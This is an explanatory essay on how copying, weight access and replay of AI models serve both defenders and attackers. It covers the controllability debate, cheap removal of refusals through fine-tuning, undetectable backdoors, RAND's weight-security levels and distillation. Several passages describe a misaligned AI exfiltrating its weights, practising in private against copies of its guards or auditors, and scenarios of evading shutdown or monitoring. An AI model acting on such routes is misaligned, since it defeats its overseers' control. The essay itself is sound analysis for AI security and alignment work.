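# How Copying, Weight Access and Replay of AI Models Serve Both Defenders and Attackers

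## The three properties and who can use them

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot consists of numbers, called weights, and a program that calculates with them. The developer, the company that builds the model, starts with random weights and adjusts them in training. A computer has the model predict a piece of text or attempt a task, measures how far off the result was, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After a very large number of these corrections, the weights contain what the model has learned. A large model has many billions of weights, stored in ordinary computer files.

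Anyone who holds the files containing a model's weights can duplicate them exactly, and the duplicate works just as the original does. A copy is a second set of the same weights, on other hardware or held by someone else. An instance is one running session of a model, such as one customer's conversation with a chatbot. Many instances can run from one set of weights at the same time, so someone who opens a hundred chat windows has a hundred instances but no copy of the weights. Many developers keep their weights private and let the public only send inputs and read outputs. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

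Replay means restoring a model to an earlier state and running it again, with the same input or a changed one, while it remembers nothing of the earlier run. A typical language model's weights stay fixed during use, so the only things that change over a session are the text so far, which the program uses to produce each new word, and any notes or files the developer lets the model keep. An engineer who saves these, along with the random numbers the program draws when it picks between likely words, can restart the session from any point. Replay doesn't undo the model's effects on the outside world, such as an email it has already sent.

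People have none of these three properties. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) cites a cost of $216,000 to $252,000 for raising an American child over 18 years, and estimates that it takes two or even three decades before that child can do productive work. Copying a digital mind would be quick and would cost as much as the hardware needed to run it. An employer also cannot reset a worker's memory to Monday morning and see how the week goes a second time.

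### One bad reply at a bank

Suppose a bank uses an AI assistant to answer customers. In one conversation out of many thousands, the assistant tells a customer somebody else's account balance.

Copying lets the bank's engineers run a few thousand instances of the assistant on a separate machine, away from real customers, to find out whether other questions produce the same kind of reply. They can also send a copy to an outside laboratory. Every copy has the flaw, including those serving customers.

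Weight access is the ability to read and change a model's weights. It lets the engineers examine the numbers the model computed while producing the bad reply, instead of guessing at the cause from a transcript. They can search those numbers for a pattern that is absent from ordinary replies, then change the weights to suppress it.

With replay, the engineers can restore the conversation to the line before the leak and have the model answer 500 times. If the model reveals the balance 3 times, the leak was a rare slip. If it reveals the balance 480 times, something in the conversation triggers the leak, and the engineers can delete one sentence after another until it stops. A human teller who had made the same mistake could give only one recollection of it, and would know there was an inquiry.

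In practice, someone can have some of these properties without the others. A bank that rents its assistant from a developer and keeps the transcripts can rerun a conversation without access to the weights, as long as the developer still offers the same model. A researcher who downloads an open-weight model can inspect every number in it, but can't replay the bank's conversation without the transcript. However, anyone who holds a copy of a model on their own hardware can also inspect its weights, and can restore and rerun it as often as they can afford the electricity.

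### The argument from controllability

Quintin Pope, a machine-learning researcher, built an argument on these properties in 2023, first alone and then with Nora Belrose in an essay called *AI is easy to control*. Belrose and Pope put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1 per cent, a figure that Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, disputes as far too low. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

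1. Whoever wants to control a mind can choose what it perceives, shape what it learns, or change its workings directly.
2. An overseer has much more power over a model's inputs than over a person's. The overseer decides everything the model sees, can try one prompt after another without the model knowing about the earlier tries, and can use the model's internals to compute the prompt that will sway that particular model most.
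3. The same goes for learning. Parents and schools govern a small part of what a child experiences. A developer chooses all of the training data and the reward for each action, and can test the result in millions of situations.
4. People can change a brain directly only by crude means, and the law forbids most of them. (Pope's example of the crudeness is getting somebody drunk to make them more agreeable.) With a model, as Byrnes also accepts, one can view any of the weights and adjust them, whereas even a mouse has far too many neurons for anyone to measure and manipulate them all in real time.
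5. Research on control goes faster with AIs. The experimenter restores the model to its exact original state after each experiment, so that no experiment interferes with the next, and can then apply a method that works to every copy. Pope imagines a process that costs 50 million dollars and yields perfect control over its subject. Spent on one person the money would be wasted; spent on an AI that runs in many copies it would be a bargain.
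6. So people should get better at controlling AIs faster than they get better at controlling each other, and each generation of controllable AIs can help to control the next.

The claims about prompts and experiments here depend on replay, the claim about internals depends on weight access, and copying makes these methods economical. Critics accept most of this list. Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher who commented under Byrnes's post, agreed that developers have better access to a model's internals, better control over its training and inputs, and better ways to study it than anyone has with people. He has doubts about AI systems that are much smarter than the smartest humans and work where few people can monitor them.

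Byrnes criticizes the experiments. He expects powerful future AI to resemble a brain in that it will keep learning while it works, changing its weights. Such an AI differs from the version the developer tested as soon as it learns something new, so every earlier result is at least open to question. Belrose answered that experimenters can include the learning in the experiment by letting the AI learn for a while in different environments and seeing what happens. Both have a point. A developer can still save and restore an AI that learns, since its changed weights are also numbers in a file, so replay still works. But tests on the original version are weaker evidence of how the AI will behave after a year of use. Byrnes thinks the difference between the two versions will be large, because he expects AIs to spend years picking up skills that nobody tested.

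Mikhail Samin (2023) argues in *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* that if an AI has its own aims and can tell a simulated environment from the real world, experimenters will see only what it does in simulations. Repeating the experiment a million times from the same saved state would not help. He adds that reading and writing a model's weights is not the same as controlling what it thinks about. He limits these objections to systems beyond human ability and accepts that the research advantages hold for weaker ones.

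### The missing premise

The properties listed above do not show that AI will be easy to control unless we also assume that only defenders can use them. Defenders are the parties responsible for the model, including developers, auditors and the security teams of anyone the model could harm. But nothing about the properties limits them to defenders, and a thief can open a file of weights just as easily.

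Pope came close to this point when he discussed jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Safeguards are all the measures against harmful use, including training the model to refuse, filtering inputs and outputs, and banning accounts. Pope argued that a model generally obeys whichever control technique somebody applied last, so a jailbroken model is still controlled, but by different people. He and Belrose wrote in their joint essay that "jailbreaks are themselves an AI control method". Pope therefore disagreed with people who take the success of jailbreaks as evidence that AIs are hard to control.

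Marks replied that the developer had wanted a model that would never, for example, say racist things, whatever the input. If a little pressure from a user makes the model say them, the developer has failed and the user has succeeded. Another commenter defended Pope by arguing that a human performs the jailbreak and the AI does not break out by itself. The commenter is right on that point, and so jailbreaks are not evidence that AIs rebel. But a bank wants an assistant that obeys the bank. An assistant that obeys whoever spoke to it last can't protect account balances, even though it is very controllable.

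Sotala counts much the same powers, namely copying, self-modification and restoring snapshots, among the advantages a digital mind would have over humans. Such a mind could make thousands or even millions of copies of itself, try a different change on each, test them over a long period and delete the ones that came out worse. This is Pope's experimental method, with the AI running the experiments. Pope accepted that AIs will be better than people at controlling themselves and other AIs. This ability becomes dangerous when an AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend.

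On the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2023, AI risk researcher Carl Shulman said that overseers can stage situations in which a slightly dishonest AI would give itself away, and can train an AI to break their own defences where it does no harm. For example, they can give an AI the task of making a blue banana appear on the screen of a computer with no network connection. They can see that the trick worked without understanding it, and no human conspiracy ever had to operate under this kind of scrutiny. He weighed these advantages against the fact that AIs run on computers and that "our cybersecurity is worse than our physical security by a lot". This weakness matters most for the missing premise, since a break-in is one way for others to gain the defenders' powers. Others can also gain them slowly, by building or obtaining a model as good. The defenders' lead time is the period in which they have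 a model or a finding before attackers have its equal.

### Six parties

An attacker is a person or organisation that tries to steal a model, misuse it or make it fail. How much an attacker, an auditor or an AI can do depends on what each of them holds.

| Party | Copying | Weight access | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes, limited only by hardware | Full | Full, including real sessions it has recorded |
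| Outside auditor | Only if the developer hands over a copy | Whatever the developer grants | Its own tests; real sessions only if the developer shares the records |
| Attacker with ordinary user access | No, but can open many instances | None | Partial: can start a fresh session and try again, in the developer's sight |
| Attacker with a copy | Yes | Full | Full and unobserved, but without the developer's records |
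| Misaligned AI inside the company | Only if its permissions, or a flaw in them, allow it | Same condition | Same condition; meanwhile the developer can replay the AI |
| Misaligned AI with a copy | Yes, if it can find hardware | Full | Full, on itself or on whichever model it has copied |

Even an ordinary user can try the same request in twenty wordings, because a new chat session usually carries nothing over from the last one. Looking for a working attack this way, on the live system, is called online search, and the developer can watch the attempts, slow them down or close the account. With a copy of the model, the same person can do offline search, where nobody else sees the attempts. An ordinary user can also train another model on the original model's outputs. This is called distillation, and it copies part of the model's ability without the weights.

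Which of the three properties an outside auditor can use depends almost entirely on the developer's goodwill. An auditor with only a user account can do less with the model than someone who has stolen it.

The misaligned AI inside the company is the oddest case because its developer can copy it, inspect its internals and replay it, yet it may be able to use the same powers itself. It runs on the developer's machines, and a developer who wants help with AI research has good reason to let it start instances, run experiments and modify other models. If it moves its own weights out of the developer's control, which is called self-exfiltration, it belongs in the last row of the table. The benefit of a copy also depends on which model it is. With a second set of its own weights, the AI can run more instances and has somewhere to hide. It can also practise against the system that guards it if it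 has that system's weights.

### Guards

The bank needs to check the assistant's replies before customers see them, and it can use human reviewers or a second AI. No bank could afford enough people to read every reply, but an AI guard can read them all for little money. After a failure, the bank's engineers can replay it and correct it in all instances at once.

Human reviewers can be harder to attack than an AI guard because an attacker can't copy a reviewer or restore her to the state she was in before she became suspicious. Every attempt on her is live, and she remembers yesterday's odd request and may mention it to a colleague. An attacker with a copy of the AI guard can fail against it ten thousand times in private, leaving no trace on the deployed guard, and then send only the input that worked. That input may well work on every instance of the guard, and it might also work on a different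 model, which is called transfer.

In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky proposes having AIs audit one another. He suggests that deceiving such an auditor would be more like deceiving a copy of oneself, which may be harder to learn than deceiving humans. This is plausible if the AI meets the auditor only live. But an AI that could run its own weights in private could practice on a copy of itself, and that copy would match the auditor very closely if both are the same model. Karnofsky worries more that the AIs might coordinate, with auditors keeping quiet about the worst problems they find. He proposes combining auditors that differ from one another, which also makes practice harder because the AI would need a copy of each. Adding a human reviewer who reads a random sample of the replies would help too, since nobody can copy the human.

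## Weight access: reading and changing a model

The bank's engineers used their weight access both to read the model and to change it. These are worth distinguishing because people can be good at changing a model while having very little idea what its weights mean.

Someone with weight access can read the weights and the model's internal activity, which consists of the intermediate numbers the model computes as it processes a text. Defenders read both in interpretability research to work out what these numbers represent. Some of this research cannot be done through a chat window. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the benefits of open-weight models, along with audits in which outsiders compare a developer's claims with the model's behaviour. Attackers read the same numbers to find weak points. If engineers can find the internal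 pattern that accompanies a refusal, an attacker with the weights can find it too and learn where to interfere. The weights also help attackers compute inputs that get past the safeguards.

Changing a model means training it further on new examples (fine-tuning) or editing particular weights directly. Safety training and all later repairs change the weights. Before releasing the weights, a developer can also attack its own model by training a copy to comply with harmful requests and measuring how dangerous that copy is. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, consider such tests necessary for open-weight models. The reason, as Toh and Jain (2026) explain in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, is that ordinary safety tests cover only the model the developer releases, and their results don't carry over to the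 versions other people make from it.

OpenAI assessed the tamper resistance of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the model scored within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's frontier closed model on a test of the practical know-how needed for dangerous biological work. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI scored about as well, so on this test the release added little to what anyone could already download. Comparing a new model with those already available is reasonable for a single developer, but every release raises the baseline for the next developer's comparison.

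An attacker does the same thing as the developer's testers, and keeps the result.

### Why refusals come off cheaply

A developer builds a chatbot in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection and picks up most of its knowledge. A much smaller amount of further training then shapes how it answers. This second stage includes refusal training, in which the developer rewards the model for declining harmful requests.

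Refusal training therefore mostly leaves a model's abilities intact and changes whether it uses them. A model trained on thousands of chemistry papers still contains the chemistry after it learns to decline questions about nerve agents, and it needs most of that chemistry to help a student or a paint manufacturer. Someone can remove the refusals with very little training because they don't have to teach the model any chemistry, which would take a lot of data and computing.

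The experiments fit this explanation. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) tested a family of open-weight chatbots whose developer, Meta, had invested heavily in safety training. Using one processor and less than $200, they reduced the refusal rate of the largest version, which has 70 billion weights, to about 1 per cent on two sets of harmful requests. The model kept its abilities on two tests of general performance. A year later, *Badllama 3* (2024) reported that the same job on a newer model of the same size took 45 minutes on one processor and less than $2.50. It estimated that the job had taken hundreds of processor-hours in 2022 and tens in 2023.

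Training can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found in *TamperBench* that even training on harmless material made models more willing to comply with harmful requests. For example, a bank could weaken an open-weight model's refusals by training the model on old customer letters.

Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models have versions fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

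### Attempts to make safeguards last

Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to train a model so that its safeguards survive later changes. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models, five of which had such a defence, against nine kinds of tampering. They tried each attack on each model 40 times with different settings, as a determined attacker might. They then kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by no more than a tenth. They set that limit because tampering can also ruin a model. Without the limit, one model's score fell from 59 to 18 per cent. A model that damaged may comply with every request but be of little use to a criminal.

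The harmfulness score ran from 0 to 1, with higher scores for answering harmful requests more fully, specifically and convincingly. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack, and the undefended models with 7 to 8 billion weights reached between 0.86 and 0.90. One defence lowered the highest harmfulness score by 0.12, but the defended model scored only 0.18 on the general test before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended version.

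The defences worked better against a weaker attack, limited to a short training run with few harmful examples. After some tuning, one defence cut the harmfulness score of an altered Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07, but that of a Llama model only from 0.56 to 0.41. Against the full attack, no version of these defences brought the score below 0.82. They may stop a casual user or slow the accidental erosion at the bank, but someone willing to try 40 settings can still defeat them.

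Inventors of such defences have often overstated their strength. Hossain and colleagues cite an earlier review which found that inventors reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but the best defence held for only several hundred when other researchers attacked it. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning can undo the safeguards of any model, so a defence can only make this harder. Bengio and colleagues report that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can also reverse unlearning, which tries to remove an ability from a finished model. This suggests that the ability was still there after unlearning.

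Tse and colleagues think the danger from the largest models lies mainly with well-resourced groups, because few others have the computing power and skill to run and retrain them. Some of them work for Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases very large open-weight models, so they have a stake in the question, but they are right that altering such models is expensive. Larger models are not necessarily more resistant, however. Hossain and colleagues found that two models with 32 and 70 billion weights were about as easy to alter as their small relatives. A larger model raises the attacker's hardware bill, but only one group needs to pay it, because a single altered copy can reach a large number of users, as Tse and colleagues warn.

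### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer can try to stop a model from acquiring a dangerous ability in the first place. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tests this by filtering text relevant to biological threats out of the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training. An attacker who wants the ability back has to teach it to the model, which takes far more training than changing how the model uses an ability it already has. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites recent experiments in which undoing the filtering took orders of magnitude more fine-tuning. In one set of experiments, on models of up to 1.8 billion weights, filtering also reduced the unwanted ability more in larger models.

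This is the most encouraging result for defenders so far, but filtering has gaps. It does not stop a model from using dangerous knowledge supplied in the prompt, so a generally capable model may still help a user who gives it the right document. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works when the developer removes a whole field of science or engineering. It does little against simpler tendencies such as abusive language, and one attempt to apply it to gpt-oss failed. They also leave open whether filtering can work where the harmful and useful abilities are nearly the same, as in computer security, where finding a flaw is the first step to both repairing and exploiting it.

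An attacker may also have the data that developers excluded from training. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. Other researchers fine-tuned the model on those genomes, which improved some of its dual-use abilities (those that serve both medicine and weapons).

Filtering takes the ability away from defenders as well as attackers, including a vaccine laboratory that downloads the filtered model. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* describes an alternative technique that produces two versions of a model, so that the developer can give the one with the dual-use ability only to trusted users. The developer then has to keep that version from leaking.

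### Easy for the builder to steer, hard for everyone else

Developers can't just make models harder to change, because they need to be able to correct them. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, calls this a dilemma between safety and security. Steerability here means how effectively an intervention can change a model's behaviour. It is authorised when builders use it to get the behaviour they intend, and unauthorised when attackers use it to get behaviour the builders have ruled out. Safety requires high authorised steerability, while security requires low unauthorised steerability. Hoscilowicz hypothesises that the gap between the two remains small in open-weight models.

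The experiment used 76 written scenarios that tempt a model to avoid shutdown, evade monitoring, copy itself or do something similar. Hoscilowicz ended each prompt with one of two short instructions. The first urged the model to finish its task without interruption and preserve its ability to act, and the second forbade deception and resistance to shutdown. A separate model judged the answers. An instruction-trained version of Qwen3 with 30 billion weights showed the unwanted behaviour in 81.69 per cent of its answers under the first instruction and 2.82 per cent under the second. Before that training, the rates were 60.00 and 25.35 per cent. Instruction training had made the model respond much more strongly to both instructions.

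Hoscilowicz also asks whether more capable models become harder to steer, as many people in AI safety fear. Under the restraining instruction, the larger instruction-trained model misbehaved in 2.82 per cent of answers and a smaller one in 4.23 per cent. That difference amounts to about one scenario, and Hoscilowicz warns against drawing conclusions from gaps of a few percentage points. The results show that a model with 30 billion weights can be very easy to steer, but they are weak evidence about far more capable systems.

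The experiment is also limited as evidence for the dilemma because all the steering went through the prompt, which requires no access to the weights, and the same researcher wrote both instructions. It shows that a model can respond strongly to whoever is typing. The argument that open weights make this worse depends on the removal experiments, in which an outsider overrode a developer's training for a few dollars.

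A hosted model can be easy for its builder to steer and hard for others because only the builder has the weights. The bank's supplier can retrain the assistant, while a customer can only type prompts. Some suppliers let customers fine-tune a hosted model, and attackers have used such services to strip safeguards, but Toh and Jain point out that the supplier can detect this and withdraw access. The separation is real but imperfect, since jailbreaks remain possible.

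Once the weights are public, everyone has the same access to the model as its builder. Hoscilowicz considers running the model in encrypted form, so that users could operate it but not alter it, but the known methods are orders of magnitude too slow for a large model. Another idea is to make the weights fragile, so that a small amount of hostile training wrecks the model's general ability. Hoscilowicz would treat this only as a deterrent, which seems right given how the defences in *TamperBench* fared. Removing the dangerous ability works to some extent, but then nobody, including the builder, can steer the model towards it. No one has yet shown how to let only the builder steer a model towards an ability that remains in public weights.

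### Which side reads better

Belrose and Pope argued that seeing all of a model's weights gives an overseer a great advantage over anything one can do with a human brain. A common reply is that having the weights is far from understanding them. An engineer can print every number in a model and still not know why it refused one request and granted another. Some critics also expect interpretability to show people how to build more capable models before it shows them how to make models safe, because inefficient design is easier to spot than a wrong goal.

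*Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) supports the first part of this reply by comparing models with software. Programmers write source code for people to read, so a reviewer can connect a line of it with what the program does. Weights have no such clear link to behaviour. Publishing the training data and training program as well doesn't solve this problem, because there is too much data to inspect closely and retraining on it would produce different weights. Very few organisations could afford to retrain the model anyway. Outsiders therefore still have to trust that the published weights came from the published data.

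Belrose's version of the argument avoids part of this objection. In the discussion under Byrnes's post, she wrote that it holds "as long as we're using some kind of white-box optimization", which means adjusting the weights directly, as ordinary training does. Nobody has to understand the resulting model to do this. But optimisation improves only what somebody can measure. If overseers can't read a model's aims, they have to judge it by its behaviour, and a model that behaves well in tests for the wrong reasons scores the same as one that behaves well for the right reasons.

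A developer that keeps its weights private has the advantage in reading them because attackers can't see them, though attackers may still learn something from a similar open-weight model, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns. With an open-weight model, both sides see the same weights, and neither understands them well. The defender needs to find every weakness, while the attacker needs only one. An attacker can exploit a weakness the day they find it, but the defender has to repair the model. Zingg and colleagues know of no lightweight and robust way to do so, which leaves expensive retraining. Even then, the repaired version protects only the people who choose to download it.

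### Backdoors that reading cannot find

Better tools may make weights easier to understand, but for some models there are mathematical reasons to think that seeing all the weights will never be enough. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model with a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that responds to a secret key. With the key, the company can get any application approved by making tiny changes to it, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested. Standard tests on ordinary applications do not reveal the backdoor.

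One of their constructions uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anybody can check. The company adds a checking routine to the model, and when an application contains a valid signature, the routine sets the answer. An examiner who can only send applications and read the answers cannot find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original, because that would mean forging a signature. The proof relies on an assumption shared by much of modern cryptography, that one-way functions exist, meaning calculations that are easy to do and practically impossible to reverse. An examiner with the weights may well notice the checking routine, which is not hidden, but still can't produce an input that triggers it.

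Their other construction uses a simple type of network that adds up many cosine waves and decides by whether the total is positive or negative. An honest trainer sets the waves at random and trains only how much each one counts. The dishonest company picks numbers that look random but conceal a key. Adding the key to an application shifts every wave by about half a period, which reverses the sign of the total and turns a rejection into an approval. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient method can tell this network from an honest one, even given all the weights, the training data and the random numbers. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are too hard for any computer to solve in a realistic time. The paper also gives a similar construction for another simple network, which assumes that a different problem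 is hard.

These results don't establish that anyone can hide a backdoor this well in a modern chatbot. The networks have a single hidden layer, which the trainer leaves random, whereas the developer of a language model trains all its layers over many steps. Goldwasser and colleagues call the construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training. Anyone who sees an application before and after the change can also work out the key by subtraction. A bank can prevent the backdoor, without having to detect it, by supplying the random numbers itself and verifying that the company used them.

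Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, instead considers an attacker who can only poison the labels on training examples, which tell the model which inputs should trigger the hidden behaviour. For the backdoor to work on new inputs, the model has to learn the attacker's rule from those examples during training. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too, so the attacker cannot plant a rule that is too hard for that defender to learn.

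Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the secret rule was simple, the attacker's models followed it with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy on new inputs, and the defender recovered it with 85 to 93 per cent accuracy. When the rule was cryptographically hard, neither side did better than chance. The defender also needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, which the weights alone do not provide. An existing search method found good enough examples when the trigger was a combination of up to eight phrases, but mostly failed with ten.

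The three results differ in what they allow the examiner to use:

| Backdoor | Examiner who can only send inputs | Examiner with full weight access |
|---|---|---|
| Signature check added to a finished model (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Cannot find any input that reveals it | May notice the check, but cannot trigger it |
| Tampered random numbers in a simple network (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Cannot detect it | Cannot detect it, even with the training data |
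| Poisoned labels (Kaneko) | Not covered by the result | Can recover the rule, given enough examples of triggers |

Weight access therefore helps a defender most against an attacker who could only add material to the training data. It guarantees much less against someone who trained the model or handled its weights, because they could insert a backdoor in other ways.

### Changing without understanding

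At present it is much easier to change a model than to understand one. Lermen and colleagues removed Llama 2's refusals with white-box optimisation, the same tool Belrose's argument relies on, and they did not need to know where in the weights the refusals were. They could check the result in an afternoon by sending the altered model harmful requests and counting the refusals. No test can show a developer that public weights will stay safe, because it would have to rule out every method of attack, including methods invented after the release.

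The ease of changing a model favours the attacker when its weights are public, unless the developer has managed to leave the dangerous knowledge out. If the weights are private, the developer can retrain the model after each failure, while everyone else can only send it inputs. The developer loses this advantage if anyone else obtains the weights.

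## Stolen copies

Someone who steals a model's weights copies the files and leaves the originals in place, so the model goes on answering customers as before. The only traces are records of who read the files and how much data left the network, and a skilled thief will try to keep those looking normal. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, notes that most intrusions by advanced hacking groups last for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts interviewed for it said that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. The absence of a reported theft is therefore weak evidence that a developer's weights are safe.

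The thief can do everything that weight access allows, including cheaply removing refusals, and no developer can watch what they do or ban them. According to RAND, the only other things they need are computing power to run the model and its architecture, meaning the arrangement of its calculations. The computing power cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (pieces of words) in 2024, and the thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights. Training such a model costs far more. RAND cites $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

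A developer also can't recall stolen weights or fix them remotely. If it later finds a prompt that gets the model to help with nerve agents, it can retrain its own copy, but the stolen copy keeps the flaw. A thief who publishes the weights turns a private model into an open-weight one. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The two models were a language model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024.

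### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and compiled 38 ways of getting at weights (attack vectors) in nine categories. Some are common, such as tricking an employee into giving up a password or attacking outdated software. Others include bribing staff, getting an accomplice hired, armed break-ins and military takeover. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods somewhere. Good security in one category doesn't make up for a gap in another, so a company that fixes every flaw in its software can still lose its weights to a bribed engineer.

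The experts also estimated how likely each kind of attacker was to succeed with each method against an average technology company. RAND puts an amateur's chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in the machine-learning software at less than 20 per cent, and a highly resourced state's at more than 80 per cent. These figures are rough averages of the experts' opinions about a single operation, and the chance that at least one attacker succeeds rises as more try. RAND sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and defined a security level for each.

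| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Login with a second factor, commercial security products |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, monitoring of all copies |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Restricted ways of using the weights, approval by several people, two independent layers of security |
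| 4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Limits on outgoing data enforced by hardware, four independent layers |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network except when in production use, eight independent layers |

The experts largely agreed about the first two levels but disagreed deeply about the last two. Some thought the measures for level 3 would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND judged level 5 impossible to achieve in 2024, and expected developers to need new hardware and probably help from national security agencies to reach it. The levels are therefore best read as informed guesses about which precautions will stop which thieves, and these guesses are less certain for the most dangerous thieves.

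### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

In late 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic stood at or just below level 3. A Reuters account in Daily Sabah notes that the newspaper cited two unnamed people and that Reuters could not verify the report. Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the White House National Security Council and has looked into both companies' defences, spoke under her own name. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* quotes her as saying that the two companies "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". The rating describes how well they could resist an attack. Newmoney's *Financial Times*, a Greek summary of the story, points out that it is not a finding that anyone has stolen their models.

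Anthropic's own account is consistent with this. A security blogger summarises the company's risk report in ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic designed its protections to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It did not design them to stop sophisticated insiders, or states that combine several software flaws nobody else knows about, and it says that no leading developer meets that standard. RAND's level 3 includes protection from insiders, so a company that leaves out the most sophisticated ones would rank roughly where the unnamed sources put it.

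Anthropic lists ten controls on its weights, including two-person approval for access, hardware security keys and limits on outgoing data. According to ai.rud.is, the public version hides caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six. Anthropic has a good reason to hide them, since a list of weak points would help thieves, but outsiders can't tell how effective the controls are.

Better protection would slow the companies down. Rosen told the Financial Times that they would have to isolate systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and give fewer employees access. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic has nevertheless recommended level 4 to the whole industry, with protection against insiders, including the chief executive. Anthropic also expects protecting models to become harder, because developers keep adding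 computing power from suppliers whose security varies and because it thinks models are improving faster than defences.

### How long a terabyte takes to steal

Limits on outgoing data exploit the size of the weights. An engineer can carry a model's architecture out of the building in their head, as RAND observes, but nobody can memorise a trillion numbers. If a model has *N* weights, each stored in *b* bytes, and a thief can move *r* bytes per second, the theft takes

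time = *N* × *b* / *r*.

One trillion weights at one byte each make 1 terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes. A connection of 10 gigabits per second carries 1.25 gigabytes per second, since a byte has 8 bits, so an attacker could copy the whole model in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. A security team would have to notice the transfer and stop it within that time. If the developer caps outgoing data at 1 gigabyte a day, the same theft takes 1,000 days, or more than two and a half years. The team then has many more chances to notice, and the model is old by the time the thief has all of it. RAND wants hardware to enforce the cap at level 4, because an attacker who controls a server may be able to change a limit set in its software. Babel's *FT*, a Ukrainian summary of a 2025 Financial Times story, describes an OpenAI rule that nothing may connect to the internet without specific approval.

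However, the cap has to leave room for legitimate traffic. If a million customers each receive a thousand words a day, at six bytes a word, that traffic comes to 6 gigabytes a day. If the developer sets the cap at 10 gigabytes a day to allow for busy days, a thief who uses only the spare 4 gigabytes needs 250 days to take 1,000 gigabytes. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such caps. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to combine with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

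Extra copies shorten the time further. If ten sites each hold the weights and each has its own cap of 1 gigabyte a day, a thief who has broken into all of them can take a different tenth from each and finish in 100 days. Compression also shortens it. Engineers often store weights less precisely to save memory, usually with a small loss in quality, and a thief who compresses them to half a byte each needs only 50 days.

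The calculation also assumes that the data leaves over the network. A terabyte disk fits in a pocket, and a network cap does not stop someone from carrying it out. An insider may also be able to raise the cap or pass off the transfer as a routine backup. A cap is therefore most useful against a distant hacker who controls a server but has no accomplice in the building.

### Distillation as partial copying

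A cap does little to stop distillation either, because the outgoing text is the product the customer pays for. A distiller sends a strong model many questions and trains a weaker one on the answers. Developers often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic and its competitors object when others do it to their models without permission.

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The average was fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so a single account could look like an ordinary customer's. Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns by patterns across accounts, such as repetitive prompts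 and shared payment methods. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

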